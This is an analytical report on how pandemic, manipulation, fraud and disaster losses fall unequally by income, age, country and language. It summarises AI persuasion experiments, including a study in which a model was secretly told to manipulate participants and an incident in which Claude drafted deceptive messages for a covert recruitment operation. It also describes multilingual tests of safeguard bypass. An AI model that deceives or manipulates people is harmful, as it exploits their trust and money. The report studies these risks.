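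India has a large effect on these figures. The WHO attributed 4.7 million excess deaths to India, about ten times the official count, and the Indian government rejected the estimate. Without India, the rate for lower-middle-income countries would be about 160 per 100,000, below the rate for rich countries. The low-income figure is even less certain because most African countries lack complete national death records, so the WHO estimated their deaths with a statistical model that drew on countries with better data. The poorest countries' death rates may therefore look lower partly because some deaths went unrecorded.

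Death rates also varied widely within each income group. An assessor who knew only countries' incomes would not have predicted that Peru, an upper-middle-income country, would have one of the highest rates in the world, or that Australia would record slightly fewer deaths than normal.

### Why age can reverse the pattern

COVID-19 kills old people far more often than young ones, and poor countries have few old people. But in a 2022 review of antibody surveys and death records, Levin and colleagues found that an infected person of any given age was roughly twice as likely to die in a developing country as in a rich one. They also found that in most of the developing countries, older people had caught the virus about as often as younger people, which suggests that families and governments there had little means of shielding older people.

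A simple calculation shows how these effects combine. Let *w* be the share of infected people in an age group, *f* the share of them who die when care is good, and *m* the number of times more likely they are to die when care is weak. The share of all infected people who die is then

*F* = *m* × (*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + *w*₃*f*₃)

Here are two invented countries and an invented disease that mostly kills the old, assuming people of every age are equally likely to catch it:

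| Age | Share of people, ageing rich country | Share of people, young poor country | Deaths per 10,000 infections, good care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 45% | 80% | 1 |
| 40 to 64 | 33% | 17% | 30 |
| 65 and over | 22% | 3% | 500 |

In the rich country, where care is good, 1.2% of infected people die. In the poor country, where care is weak and *m* is 2, 0.42% die. At any given age, a patient is twice as likely to die in the poor country, yet its overall death rate per infection is only about a third of the rich country's. The poor country's overall rate would be higher only if its patients were nearly six times as likely to die at any given age.

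Suppose another disease kills 0.5% of infected people at every age when care is good. It would kill 0.5% in the rich country and 1% in the poor one. Being young gives no protection, so the poor country is worse off whenever *m* is above 1. The 1918 influenza was closer to this case, since it killed an unusually large number of adults in their twenties and thirties.

In the countries that Levin and colleagues studied, about 0.5% of infected people died, much as in rich countries, because weaker care raised the death rate roughly as much as younger populations lowered it. Many of the countries studied were middle-income and had more old people than Liberia does.

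Death counts also give the death of a 25-year-old the same weight as that of an 85-year-old. Counting years of life lost instead would make a disease that kills the young look even worse for poor countries, and would make the harm from COVID-19 look less concentrated in rich ones.

### What vaccines changed

Vaccines arrived at the end of 2020, and rich countries had bought most of the early supply. By the end of 2021, most people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London modelled the first year of vaccination in 185 countries and estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths, about 12.2 million of them in high-income and upper-middle-income countries.

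The international vaccine-sharing scheme COVAX aimed to vaccinate 20% of the population in each country it supported, and the WHO wanted every country to reach 40% by the end of 2021. Watson and colleagues estimate that meeting the COVAX target would have saved about 157,000 more lives, and meeting the WHO target about 599,000. In low-income countries, reaching 40% would have more than doubled the number of deaths that vaccines prevented.

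An additional 599,000 is only 3% of 19.8 million. The countries that fell short had mostly young populations, and many of their people had already had the virus, so an average dose there would have prevented fewer deaths than one in Italy. But rich countries gave their last doses to people at much lower risk than those who got the first. On the invented figures above, an infected pensioner in the poor country is 1,000 times as likely to die as an infected 30-year-old in the rich one. If both were unvaccinated and equally likely to catch the disease, sending the 30-year-old's dose abroad would have saved far more lives. Watson and colleagues' targets don't account for this, because they add doses for countries that fell short without taking any from the others.

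Researchers dispute how many lives the vaccines saved. In 2025 Ioannidis and colleagues estimated only about 2.5 million through 2024, using more conservative assumptions about how deadly the infections would have been. If they are right, unequal supply probably also caused fewer deaths than previously estimated. If a disease killed people of all ages, however, a late vaccine would do much more harm in a young country than it did with COVID-19.

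### When somebody chooses where it starts

An attacker who releases a pathogen can choose where the outbreak begins. If the disease doesn't spread from person to person, that choice almost entirely determines who is harmed. The anthrax letters of 2001, for example, killed five people, all in the United States.

When a disease is contagious, the attacker's choice of target soon has little effect on who most of the victims are. Suppose an attacker infects 1,000 people in a rich capital, and each infected person passes the disease to two others five days later. After ten rounds of transmission, or about seven weeks, some 2 million people have caught it. The attacker infected only one in 2,000 of them directly, and the rest caught it because of where they live, work and travel. Anthropic gives priority to pathogens that could cause a pandemic, for which the choice of target least predicts who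 the eventual victims will be.

Where a pandemic starts still affects how much warning each country gets. In the same example, a country that gets its first cases four weeks later would have an outbreak about 50 times smaller on any given date. A government with masks in a warehouse and laboratories that can test for the disease could use those weeks to slow the spread. A government with neither would mostly have the same epidemic a month later. Ferguson thought that school closures and masks might be the best hope for countries without access to medical treatments, and both depend on acting early. Several releases at once would remove much of the warning and, like simultaneous cyberattacks, leave less foreign help available.

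Vaccine exports might also stop sooner after a deliberate attack. India halted most of its vaccine exports in 2021 when its own epidemic surged. After an attack, a government would have an additional reason to keep its stocks, since the attacker might strike again. Unequal supply could then cause greater losses than in a natural pandemic of the same size.

But AI might help poorer countries with defence. In September Anthropic described an exercise in which five biologists, each working with a specialist in AI models, planned a response to a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included an expert in plant diseases. Those teams' plans scored only slightly higher than the others, and the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had an expert. Countries with few specialists would gain the most from this kind of help, and a crop disease would be most dangerous to people who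 already spend most of their income on food. But the test was very small, with only five teams, and Anthropic restricts its strongest models' help with sensitive biology, so a laboratory in Monrovia might need an exemption to use them for the same work.

Nobody can know in advance whether a new weapon would kill mainly the old, as COVID-19 did, or people of all ages, but an assessor can show both possibilities. The table below divides Righetti's 12,000 additional expected deaths a year in the same proportions as the deaths in each past pandemic. "Richer" means developed countries in the influenza projection and high-income countries in the WHO figures. These groups are similar but not identical.

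| | 1918 pattern | COVID-19 pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in richer countries | about 500 | 1,800 |
| Deaths in poorer countries | about 11,500 | 10,200 |
| Risk per person in poorer countries, compared with richer ones | about 5 times as high | about the same |

Righetti's estimate of how many people would die once a disease takes off is the same with or without AI, because AI affects only the earlier steps. Filling in such a table would therefore require no new tests of the AI models.

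## Persuasion, fraud and differences between audiences

Manipulation works only if someone receives a message, accepts it and acts on it, whereas a pathogen can infect people whatever they believe. People differ at each step of manipulation. Some never talk politics with a chatbot, for example, and others send their savings to a stranger. AI developers test for manipulation much less than for weapons or cyberattacks, and the largest experiments mostly report averages despite these differences.

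### How developers treat manipulation

Until April 2025, OpenAI tested its models for persuasion before releasing them. It then dropped persuasion from the capabilities it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework*. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that OpenAI would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and watch for violations after release.

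Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher at the Brookings Institution, objected that this "ignores context". Persuasion might be extremely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states, even if most users are in little danger. A safety researcher who asked not to be named thought the change reasonable, because manipulation is a vaguer danger than a chemical attack and is hard to test for before release. Monitoring could even show more accurately than laboratory tests who the victims are. But OpenAI can monitor only its own models, so it would miss propaganda made with models downloaded from other developers.

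OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists it as a systemic risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI estimates severity and probability for the other three risks but not for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and still prefers monitoring to tests before release. Its examples are influence operations (organised campaigns to sway public opinion), election interference and attempts to undermine democracy, so it is unclear whether the category includes a scam that empties thousands of bank accounts.

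Google does set a threshold, which it also calls exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google also tracks a lower grade of harm for biological and chemical weapons, but not for manipulation. It recommends only moderate security against theft of a model that reaches the threshold, because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

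Those defences are weakest where the government is doing the manipulating. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user, based alongside an Iranian domestic surveillance unit, who cloned the voices of three Iranian writers for propaganda and prepared stories for the Supreme Leader's succession. Iranians can't count on a free press or an independent election authority to expose a campaign like that.

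### Three large experiments

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The participants were adults fluent in English, recruited through a survey site, and most discussed British policy proposals. Each participant rated a proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Relative to a chat about a neutral topic, AI moved opinion by about 13 points, elite competitive debaters by 8, professional canvassers by 7 and ordinary people by 5.

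In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than the debaters they had coached. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants were hardly any more likely to feel deceived by a persuader who made more false claims. Five to ten months later, the 13-point effect had shrunk to 2 points.

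A company that wanted to sway its users would have to do it while they were asking about something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The study tested persuasion about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Two other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

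The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation moved it by 0.36 (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person is from the average). These are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, and the margin of error on the covert arguments' shift includes zero.

One reason for the gap is exposure. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned at all, although the researchers had added news stories and conversation starters to bring up the economy. The average effect is the share of people reached multiplied by the effect on those reached:

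0.034 ≈ 0.51 × 0.067

Here 0.51 is the share of people to whom the chatbot argued its assigned side because of the experiment. Even their views shifted only about a fifth as much as those of people who had the open conversation, probably because a sentence or two in passing is a weak argument. The covert group also found the chatbot slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind's experiments on Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to make decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some read cards that argued for one option. Others talked to the model, which had hidden instructions to promote one option. In half of these conversations, the instructions also told it to use manipulative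 tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt.

The model had the most influence on choices about money. Among people who at first preferred the other investment fund, 65% switched after talking to the manipulative version, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. People who had talked to it were also more willing to stake a small bonus on their choice (62% compared with 52%). It had much less influence on choices about supplements. Telling the model to manipulate people usually didn't make it more persuasive, though it raised the share of its replies about policy that contained manipulative tactics from 9% to 30%.

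| | Participants | Where | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 6,923 | Recruited online, mostly on British issues | AI beat humans clearly in 45 of 49 groups |
| Velez and colleagues | 3,160 | Three US states | 17 groups compared, most differences too uncertain to establish |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 10,101 | Britain, US, India | India differed from the other two on most measures |

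Hackenburg and colleagues measured AI's lead over human persuaders within each of the 45 groups in the first row, which is different from how easily each group changes its mind. If AI moves one group by 20 points and humans move it by 14, its lead is 6. If AI moves another group by 8 and humans by 2, its lead is also 6, though the first group is far easier to persuade.

The people most at risk may also be missing from these samples. Velez and colleagues emailed almost 5 million voters, and about one in 1,100 enrolled. Of those who answered the final survey, 84% had voted in 2024, compared with 72% of all registered voters in the three states. In Florida, the only one of the three states that records race in its voter file, Black voters made up 12% of registered voters but 6% of the final respondents.

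### How an average can hide a few large shifts

An average shift says little about individuals. Suppose a persuasive chatbot talks to 10,000 people about a stranger's investment offer, and their trust in it, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises by 1 point on average:

average shift = share of people who move × distance each of them moves

| | Everyone moves slightly | A few move a long way |
|---|---|---|
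| People who move | 10,000 | 200 |
| Distance each moves | 1 point | 50 points |
| Average shift | 1 point | 1 point |
| People who send money | 0 | 200 |

The last row holds if everyone starts with 30 to 50 points of trust and sends money only when their trust is above 70. An experiment that reported only the average would make the two chatbots look equally dangerous.

The large shifts would be hard to find without knowing which groups to compare. In Velez and colleagues' study, 1,154 people in the covert group answered the final survey, and 2% of them would be 23 people. If those 23 were all over 80, say, and the researchers compared age groups, a jump of 50 points would stand out. If they had no recorded trait in common, the main sign would be a slightly wider spread of answers, with the standard deviation rising from perhaps 30 points to 31.

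The average effect across people is often enough to assess the risk to elections, since each vote counts the same and a small shift among millions of voters can decide a close race. It is a poor measure of the risk from fraud, because most people lose nothing and a few lose almost everything.

### Differences between Britain, the United States and India

Akbulut and colleagues compared each pair of countries on four outcomes for each of the three topics. India differed from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while Britain and the United States differed in 5 of 12. A test on British volunteers would therefore have predicted American results fairly well and Indian results badly.

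On policy and health, Indian participants were less likely than the others to become more convinced of what they already believed. But they were more likely to sign a petition, ask to speak to an adviser, or give up part of their bonus for a donation or a supplement trial.

These comparisons don't show whether AI persuades Indians more or less, because they combine people who talked to the model with people who only read cards. Indian participants may be more willing to sign petitions in general. To isolate the model's effect, an analyst would subtract the signing rate for the cards from the rate for the model within each country, then compare the differences. Suppose 50% of Indians sign after talking to the model and 45% after reading the cards, while in Britain the figures are 40% and 30%. Indians sign more often in both cases, but the model adds 5 percentage points in India and 10 in Britain.

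### Who loses money to fraud

Fraud leaves better records than political persuasion, because victims can say what they lost. Americans reported losing more than $16 billion to internet crime in 2024, according to the FBI. People over 60 reported nearly $5 billion of that, more than any other age group.

Older people don't seem to fall for scams more often, though. Among people who reported a fraud to the Federal Trade Commission in 2024, about 44% of those in their twenties had lost money, compared with about a quarter of those in their seventies. The older victims lost more, with a median of around $1,000 compared with roughly $400. Older people usually have more savings to take. The lower share who lost money may mean that older people are better at recognising a scam, or that they are more willing to report one that failed. Many victims of all ages never complain, so the true totals are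 certainly higher than those reported.

Neither agency's figures show losses by income, so they don't distinguish someone who loses $50,000 out of $500,000 in savings from someone who loses their last $800 and can't pay the rent.

Cheap AI could make it profitable to defraud people with little money, and to attack small clinics that ransomware gangs now ignore. A romance scam, in which the criminal poses as a lover and then asks for money, can take weeks of messages. If each attempt takes $200 of labour and one in 100 succeeds, the criminal needs at least $20,000 from each victim to break even. If a model writes the messages for $4, then $400 from each victim is enough at the same success rate.

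Criminals have begun to use AI in this way. Anthropic disrupted a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users. It also found a French-speaking criminal developing an online shop for stolen payment cards, with a map of the victims' addresses. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they are weak evidence of how often scammers use AI or which groups lose most.

### Languages

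Speakers of less common languages have also had some protection, because a foreign scammer who writes the language badly is easy to spot. One case in Anthropic's report suggests that this protection is disappearing. A China-based user who knew no Arabic planned a covert operation to recruit people in Syria. Claude wrote messages in the Syrian dialect, translated replies as they arrived and, in the role of an expert consultant, checked whether the deception was convincing. It refused some of the most serious requests, including covert interrogation. The purpose was espionage, but a romance scam requires much the same skills.

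The model's own safeguards then matter more, and they may not work equally well in every language. Government AI safety institutes and their partners tested this in a joint exercise, led by Singapore and published in 2025. The other participants included Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Britain, France and the European Union. The testers gave two openly downloadable models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, French, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards.

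Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and the size of the gap depended on the language and the kind of request. The automated graders were also less reliable in some languages than in others, so a developer who relied on them could miss part of the problem. The models are now about two years old, so the exercise is better evidence that such gaps occur than of how large they are today.

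Weaker safeguards in one language first endanger the people who speak it, because a local scammer can get help that would be refused in English. Criminals elsewhere can also make requests in that language and have the answers translated, so closing the gap would benefit English speakers too. A developer therefore has a reason to pay for safety tests in Swahili even if it has few customers in Kenya.

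### Whether poorer or less educated people are easier to persuade

The evidence is mixed on whether manipulation mainly threatens the poor and the less educated, and some of it suggests the opposite. A planner who assumes that it does might direct warnings and training at these groups.

The political scientist John Zaller argued in the 1990s that a message changes someone's mind only if they both receive it and accept it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages but have more arguments with which to reject them. With invented numbers:

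| Attention to politics | Receive the message | Accept it if received | Change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Middle | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% |

Here the middle group is the easiest to persuade. If attention rises with education, the least educated people may be protected because they never hear the argument. An experiment that pays everyone to sit through a conversation removes that protection, because everyone hears the argument and the first column of percentages becomes 100%.

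Studies of real messages have not found one group that is reliably persuaded. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested political advertisements in 59 experiments and found small effects whoever was watching. Who falls for fraud depends more on the type of fraud. A survey of victims by the AARP Foundation, an American charity for older people, found in 2011 that investment fraud victims tended to have higher incomes and more education than the general public, while lottery scams more often caught people with less of both. Criminals offer each group something it finds plausible, such as a share tip for people who own shares.

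The AI experiments add a little evidence on each side. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among less informed participants (7.0 points) than among better informed ones (5.4 points). But knowing little about British policy is different from having little schooling, and the figures again measure AI's lead rather than how easily each group was persuaded. India is much poorer than Britain or the United States, yet its participants changed their beliefs less on some measures and acted more readily on others. People who do paid online tasks are also unlikely to be typical of India's poor. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants about their familiarity with AI, and asked those in the investment task about their financial knowledge, so the same data could help separate the effects of knowledge and country.

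Velez and colleagues recorded each participant's education and household income, but the average effect was so small that even 3,160 people were too few to compare groups. The margin of error on the difference between two halves of a sample is about twice the margin on the overall average. If the poorer half had moved twice as far as the average and the richer half not at all, the study would have had only about an even chance of detecting the difference. The open conversation had a much larger effect, so the same sample could reveal a gap between richer and poorer participants even if it were less than a third of the average shift. Developers that already run such conversations could report results by income and education at little extra cost, provided they recruit enough people with low incomes and little schooling.

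## Weighted losses and per-person limits in disaster and safety regulation

Flood and earthquake statistics, like the fraud figures, count a lost dollar the same whether its owner was rich or poor. Economists at the World Bank correct for this by measuring how much a loss affects the person who suffers it. Britain's safety regulator instead limits the risk that any one person may face, whatever the total risk.

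### From damaged property to lost well-being

Hallegatte, Vogt-Schilb and colleagues (2017), in *Unbreakable*, cover floods, windstorms, earthquakes and tsunamis in 117 countries. They divide each country into the poorest fifth of its people and everyone else, and work through four steps for both groups:

1. Asset losses: the value of the property a disaster reaches, multiplied by the fraction it destroys.
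2. Income losses: a herder who loses a third of the herd loses about a third of the income from it, while a pensioner's income hardly changes, because the whole country pays for pensions. Slow rebuilding makes the loss last longer.
3. Consumption losses: savings, insurance, money from relatives and government aid replace some of the lost income.
4. Well-being losses: each dollar of lost consumption counts for more if the person who loses it is poor, or loses a lot at once.

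The last step counts concentrated losses as worse even among people with equal incomes. Suppose ten households each live on $10,000 a year. Under the formula Hallegatte and colleagues use, one household losing $5,000 is about 60% worse than all ten losing $500 each, although the total is the same. They therefore state a well-being loss as the fall in national consumption that would do equal damage if everyone shared it.

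The 2005 floods in Mumbai destroyed about 35 billion rupees of assets. Government aid covered roughly a tenth of household losses, and total consumption fell by 39 billion rupees. Poor households were 71% more likely to be flooded than average ones, and the poor people affected lost about 60% more of their wealth than others did. With these differences included, the well-being loss came to about 60 billion rupees.

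Hallegatte and colleagues define socioeconomic resilience as a ratio:

socioeconomic resilience = asset losses ÷ well-being losses

Mumbai's resilience, the ratio of damage to the resulting loss of well-being, was 57%. A lower figure means that each rupee of damage reduces well-being more, and a planner can use the ratio to convert damage into lost well-being. In Vietnam, a project that prevents $1 million of damage a year is worth $1.4 million in well-being in Binh Dinh province, where resilience is 69%, and $3.4 million in Kien Giang, where it is 29%.

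The method also puts a value on measures that save no property, whereas an analysis of asset losses alone would value them at zero. Rebuilding Mumbai a third faster would have cut the well-being loss by 3.6%. Doubling either government aid or the share of income that came from outside the flooded area would have cut it by 9 or 10%.

Across the 117 countries, disasters destroy an average of $327 billion of assets a year and cause well-being losses equivalent to $520 billion. The poorest fifth of people in each country bear 11% of the asset losses but 47% of the well-being losses. Dividing well-being losses by asset losses gives a loss of about $6.80 in well-being per dollar of damage for the poorest fifth and $0.95 for everyone else.

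*Global Socio-economic Resilience to Natural Disasters* (Middelanis, Jafino and colleagues, 2025), a newer World Bank study of 132 countries, estimates a larger well-being loss, $2 for each $1 of damage, but a smaller share for the poorest people. The poorest fifth bear 9% of the asset losses and 33% of the well-being loss, so a dollar of damage to them still does about five times as much harm as a dollar of damage to everyone else. The multiple depends on the model, but it is large in both.

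Hallegatte and colleagues leave out drought and many small island states. They also leave out deaths and injuries, which is a serious gap because low-income countries had 9% of recorded disasters between 1980 and 2011 but 48% of the deaths. Their method is therefore much better suited to a cyberattack on a payroll system than to a pandemic, for which health economists have their own inequality measures.

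### Protecting the poorest fifth or everyone else

Hallegatte and colleagues compare two ways of moving people out of the path of disasters. Both cut the share of the population exposed by 5%, but one protects only people in the poorest fifth and the other only people outside it.

| Who gets the protection | Asset losses avoided per year | Well-being losses avoided per year |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | $7 billion | $40 billion |
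| Everyone else | $19 billion | $22 billion |

If protecting either group cost the same, a planner who counts property would protect the better off, and one who counts well-being would protect the poor. The table leaves out the cost of protection, which could change either choice. On the asset figures, protecting the poor is better value only if it costs less than 37% as much as protecting the others. On the well-being figures, it is better value even at 1.8 times the cost. Between those two points, the two measures lead to different choices.

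Making buildings stronger produces the same reversal. Making the property of 5% of the population 30% less fragile would save the world $6 billion in assets and $7 billion in well-being a year if those people were better off. If they were poor, it would save $2 billion in assets and $14 billion in well-being. Middelanis and colleagues include costs and find that measures aimed at people with low incomes usually prevent more well-being loss per dollar spent.

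Some measures are worth their cost whether or not a dollar lost by a poor person counts for more than a dollar lost by a rich one. Hallegatte and colleagues estimate that giving everyone access to early warnings of storms and floods would save $13 billion in assets and $22 billion in well-being a year, at a cost of very roughly $1 billion.

### The equity weight

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar does less for a person the more they already have. The simplest version of this assumption is that the benefit of one more dollar to a person with income *y* is

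*y*^(−η)

The Greek letter η (eta) stands for how fast the benefit falls. If η is 1.4, a 1% rise in income reduces the benefit of another dollar by about 1.4%. Now take a reference income *R*, such as the national median. A dollar lost by someone on *y* does more damage than a dollar lost by someone on *R* by the factor

*y*^(−η) ÷ *R*^(−η) = (*R* ÷ *y*)^η

This factor is the equity weight. An analyst multiplies each person's loss by their weight and adds up the results. Someone on one twentieth of the reference income has a weight of 20 if η is 1, or about 66 (20^1.4) if η is 1.4.

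| Income compared with the reference | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 1.3 | η = 1.4 | η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One twentieth | 1 | 20 | 49 | 66 | 89 |
| Half | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five times | 1 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

When η is 0, every dollar counts the same, as in an ordinary sum of losses. When η is 1, equal percentage losses are equally bad, so $50 taken from a person on $1,000 matters as much as $1,000 taken from a person on $20,000. When η is above 1, the poorer person's 5% loss matters more. Hallegatte and colleagues use 1.5.

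The choice of η has little effect on the weight for people near the reference income but a large effect for the very poor. Income per head in Liberia is about one twentieth of Costa Rica's, so η matters most in comparisons between countries. The simple weight works only for small losses. A household that loses half its income suffers more than the weight implies, because each further dollar lost matters more as the household gets poorer.

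The World Bank's totals also do not weight one country against another. Germany and Senegal both have a resilience of about 76%, so $100 of damage in either is equivalent to about $130 of lost national consumption. Hallegatte and colleagues point out that $130 is a little over a day's average income in Germany and more than 40 days' in Senegal. In the global total of $520 billion, these dollars count equally. To compare victims in the two countries, an assessor would have to give both the same reference income.

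### Official use in Britain and the United States

The British Treasury's manual for judging public spending, the *Green Book*, allows equity weights. Its 2022 edition uses median income as the reference, sets η at 1.3, and advises analysts to show unweighted results as well. Departments rarely apply the weights.

Governments also use η to help decide how heavily to discount benefits that arrive decades from now, since people in the future will probably be richer and a dollar should do less for them. This is why the UK government's *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review* has a section on η. The 2022 *Green Book* used a value of 1 for discounting and 1.3 for equity weights. It's hard to see why the value of an extra dollar should fall faster with income between two people alive today than between two generations.

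In April 2023, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed equity weights in a draft revision of Circular A-4, its guide to assessing the costs and benefits of regulations. The final version, issued that November, kept them, as Xie notes in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. OMB set η at 1.4 and let agencies decide whether to use the weights. A household with a third of the median income would have had a weight of 4.7, and one with ten times the median a weight of 0.04.

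OMB made an exception for deaths. American agencies value every life saved at the same sum, around $12 million, although richer people will pay more to reduce their own risk of dying. OMB assumed that this willingness to pay rises with income at the same rate at which the equity weight falls. If *V* is what a person on the reference income would pay, the weighted value for a person on income *y* is

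*V* × (*y* ÷ *R*)^1.4 × (*R* ÷ *y*)^1.4 = *V*

The two factors cancel, so a single value for everyone already includes the weights. Some economists replied that willingness to pay rises less than proportionally with income, in which case the factors don't quite cancel. Still, an assessor who only values lives in proportion to national income omits the second factor, the weight that brings a Liberian death back up to equality with an American one.

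The weights lasted less than fifteen months. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the new circular and bring back the 2003 version. In a comment on the 2023 draft, the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), a research group at George Washington University, had predicted "repeated revisions to the A4 as the political winds blow".

### Objections to the weights

Critics complain most about η itself. Another comment from the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) warned that weights make policymakers think they are making a scientific decision when "the value judgment is buried in the numbers". Hallegatte and colleagues more or less agree, calling their own value of 1.5 a normative choice. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argues by contrast that ordinary cost-benefit analysis has a "clear empirical flaw" because it ignores the fact that an extra dollar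 benefits richer people less.

Both are partly right, because η reflects how quickly money loses its usefulness as people get richer and also how much extra priority the worse off deserve beyond that, as prioritarians believe they do. Studies of saving, insurance and reported happiness can help to answer the first question, which is factual, but no study can answer the second, which is moral. Leaving out the weights doesn't avoid the judgement, because an unweighted sum sets η to 0. That implies another $100 does as much for a millionaire as for a street trader, which hardly anybody believes.

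An analyst can avoid choosing η by working out the value at which the decision would change. Suppose one flood barrier prevents *A* dollars of damage a year in an area with the reference income, another prevents *B* dollars in a poorer area where people live on *y*, and both cost the same. They are equally good when

η = ln(*A* ÷ *B*) ÷ ln(*R* ÷ *y*)

Hallegatte and colleagues compare a barrier that saves $10 million a year in a rich district of the capital with one that saves $5 million a year in a poorer town. If people in the town have a quarter of the district's income, the town's barrier is better whenever η is above 0.5, and every official value is well above that. If they have half the income, the town's barrier is better only when η is above 1. Someone who finds 1.3 or 1.4 a little high could then reasonably prefer the barrier in the capital.

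Weights can also justify wasteful ways of helping the poor. Suppose a sea wall costs taxpayers $3 million and saves $1 million for poor households with a weight of 4. If the taxpayers have a weight of 1, the wall passes the weighted test because its weighted benefits of $4 million exceed its costs of $3 million. But if the government gave the households $2 million in cash instead, they would gain twice as much and the taxpayers would save $1 million.

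That is a good argument against the wall if the government will hand over the cash. Often it won't, and the taxes needed to fund the payments have drawbacks, such as discouraging work. The alternative barely exists between countries, since no tax system moves money from Americans to Liberians. Cash also can't replace some things, such as a patient's medical history that somebody has erased.

But where cash payments are possible, analysts should consider them, and weighting shows how much good they do. Hallegatte and colleagues find that payments to disaster victims produce more than $1.30 of well-being for each dollar in every country they studied, and more than $4 in eleven of them, including Brazil and Zambia. Analysts should weight costs as well as benefits. If a water company pays for better security by raising everyone's bills, poor customers bear part of the cost, and the measure may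 look worse with weighting than without it.

The remaining difficulty is that data on some groups are poor. Blomquist, in *Advice on Guidance*, a peer review of the American draft, warns that it is hard to estimate effects on groups about which there is little evidence. The weights magnify any mistake. If a farming family eats half of what it grows, surveys may record only half of its true income. At an η of 1.4, correcting the error would cut a weight of 66 to 25. Adjusting incomes for lower prices in poor countries would also reduce the weights. Ignoring income would still be the bigger error in this case, because it would set the weight at 1.

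Blomquist would keep ordinary market values for the main estimate and show separately how each group fares. An official who saw that a measure saves $19 million for one group and $7 million for another would have to decide openly which mattered more. This works well with two groups and one measure, but with thirty measures and ten groups, the official will apply some weighting anyway, probably without writing it down.

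### Vulnerability indices

Planners without good income data often use a vulnerability index, which combines factors such as poverty, age and housing into one score. The best-known American example is part of the National Risk Index, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) uses to rank counties and smaller areas by their risk from 18 natural hazards.

Zuzak, Mowrer and colleagues (2022), in *The national risk index*, describe how FEMA estimates the expected annual loss: the value exposed, multiplied by how often the hazard occurs, multiplied by the fraction it has destroyed in the past. For a county with $2 billion of buildings, where a flood comes every 50 years on average and destroys 5% of their value, the result is $2 million a year. FEMA then adjusts for the people who live there. The emergency-software company Juvare gives the formula as

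risk = expected annual loss × social vulnerability ÷ community resilience

Community resilience here is a score built from 49 indicators, such as the quality of housing and local institutions, and is unrelated to the World Bank's ratio.

The adjustment is modest compared with an equity weight. In the 2023 version, FEMA scaled the ratio of vulnerability to resilience to run from 0.5 to 2, so losses in the most vulnerable county could count at most four times as much as losses in the least vulnerable one. A county with $1 million of expected losses could therefore never outrank one with $5 million. An equity weight with an η of 1.4 produces the same fourfold difference when one place has 2.7 times the income of another.

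Critics also object that the weights inside such a score are arbitrary. Here are two invented districts, scored from 0 to 100 on two indicators:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty | 30 | 70 |
| Share of people over 65 | 90 | 40 |
| Score with equal weights | 60 | 55 |
| Score if poverty counts double | 50 | 60 |

District A is more vulnerable under equal weights, but District B is more vulnerable if poverty counts double. Neither scheme is correct in general, because age matters more in a heatwave or an outbreak like COVID-19, and poverty matters more when wages stop. Officials using an index designed for floods could send help to the wrong district after a cyberattack. Hallegatte and colleagues claim their model has an advantage because it bases the importance of each factor on how losses arise in a given country, whereas most indices use the same weights everywhere.

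Members of the public told FEMA that giving every social factor equal weight might fail to identify the communities most at risk, according to *Disaster Risk* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. In late 2025 FEMA replaced its source of vulnerability data with a Census Bureau product that its own working group had rejected in 2022. The group had worried that errors in the product could make more vulnerable places look less vulnerable, and vice versa. FEMA officials told GAO that the change fit the administration's priorities better and still complied with the law.

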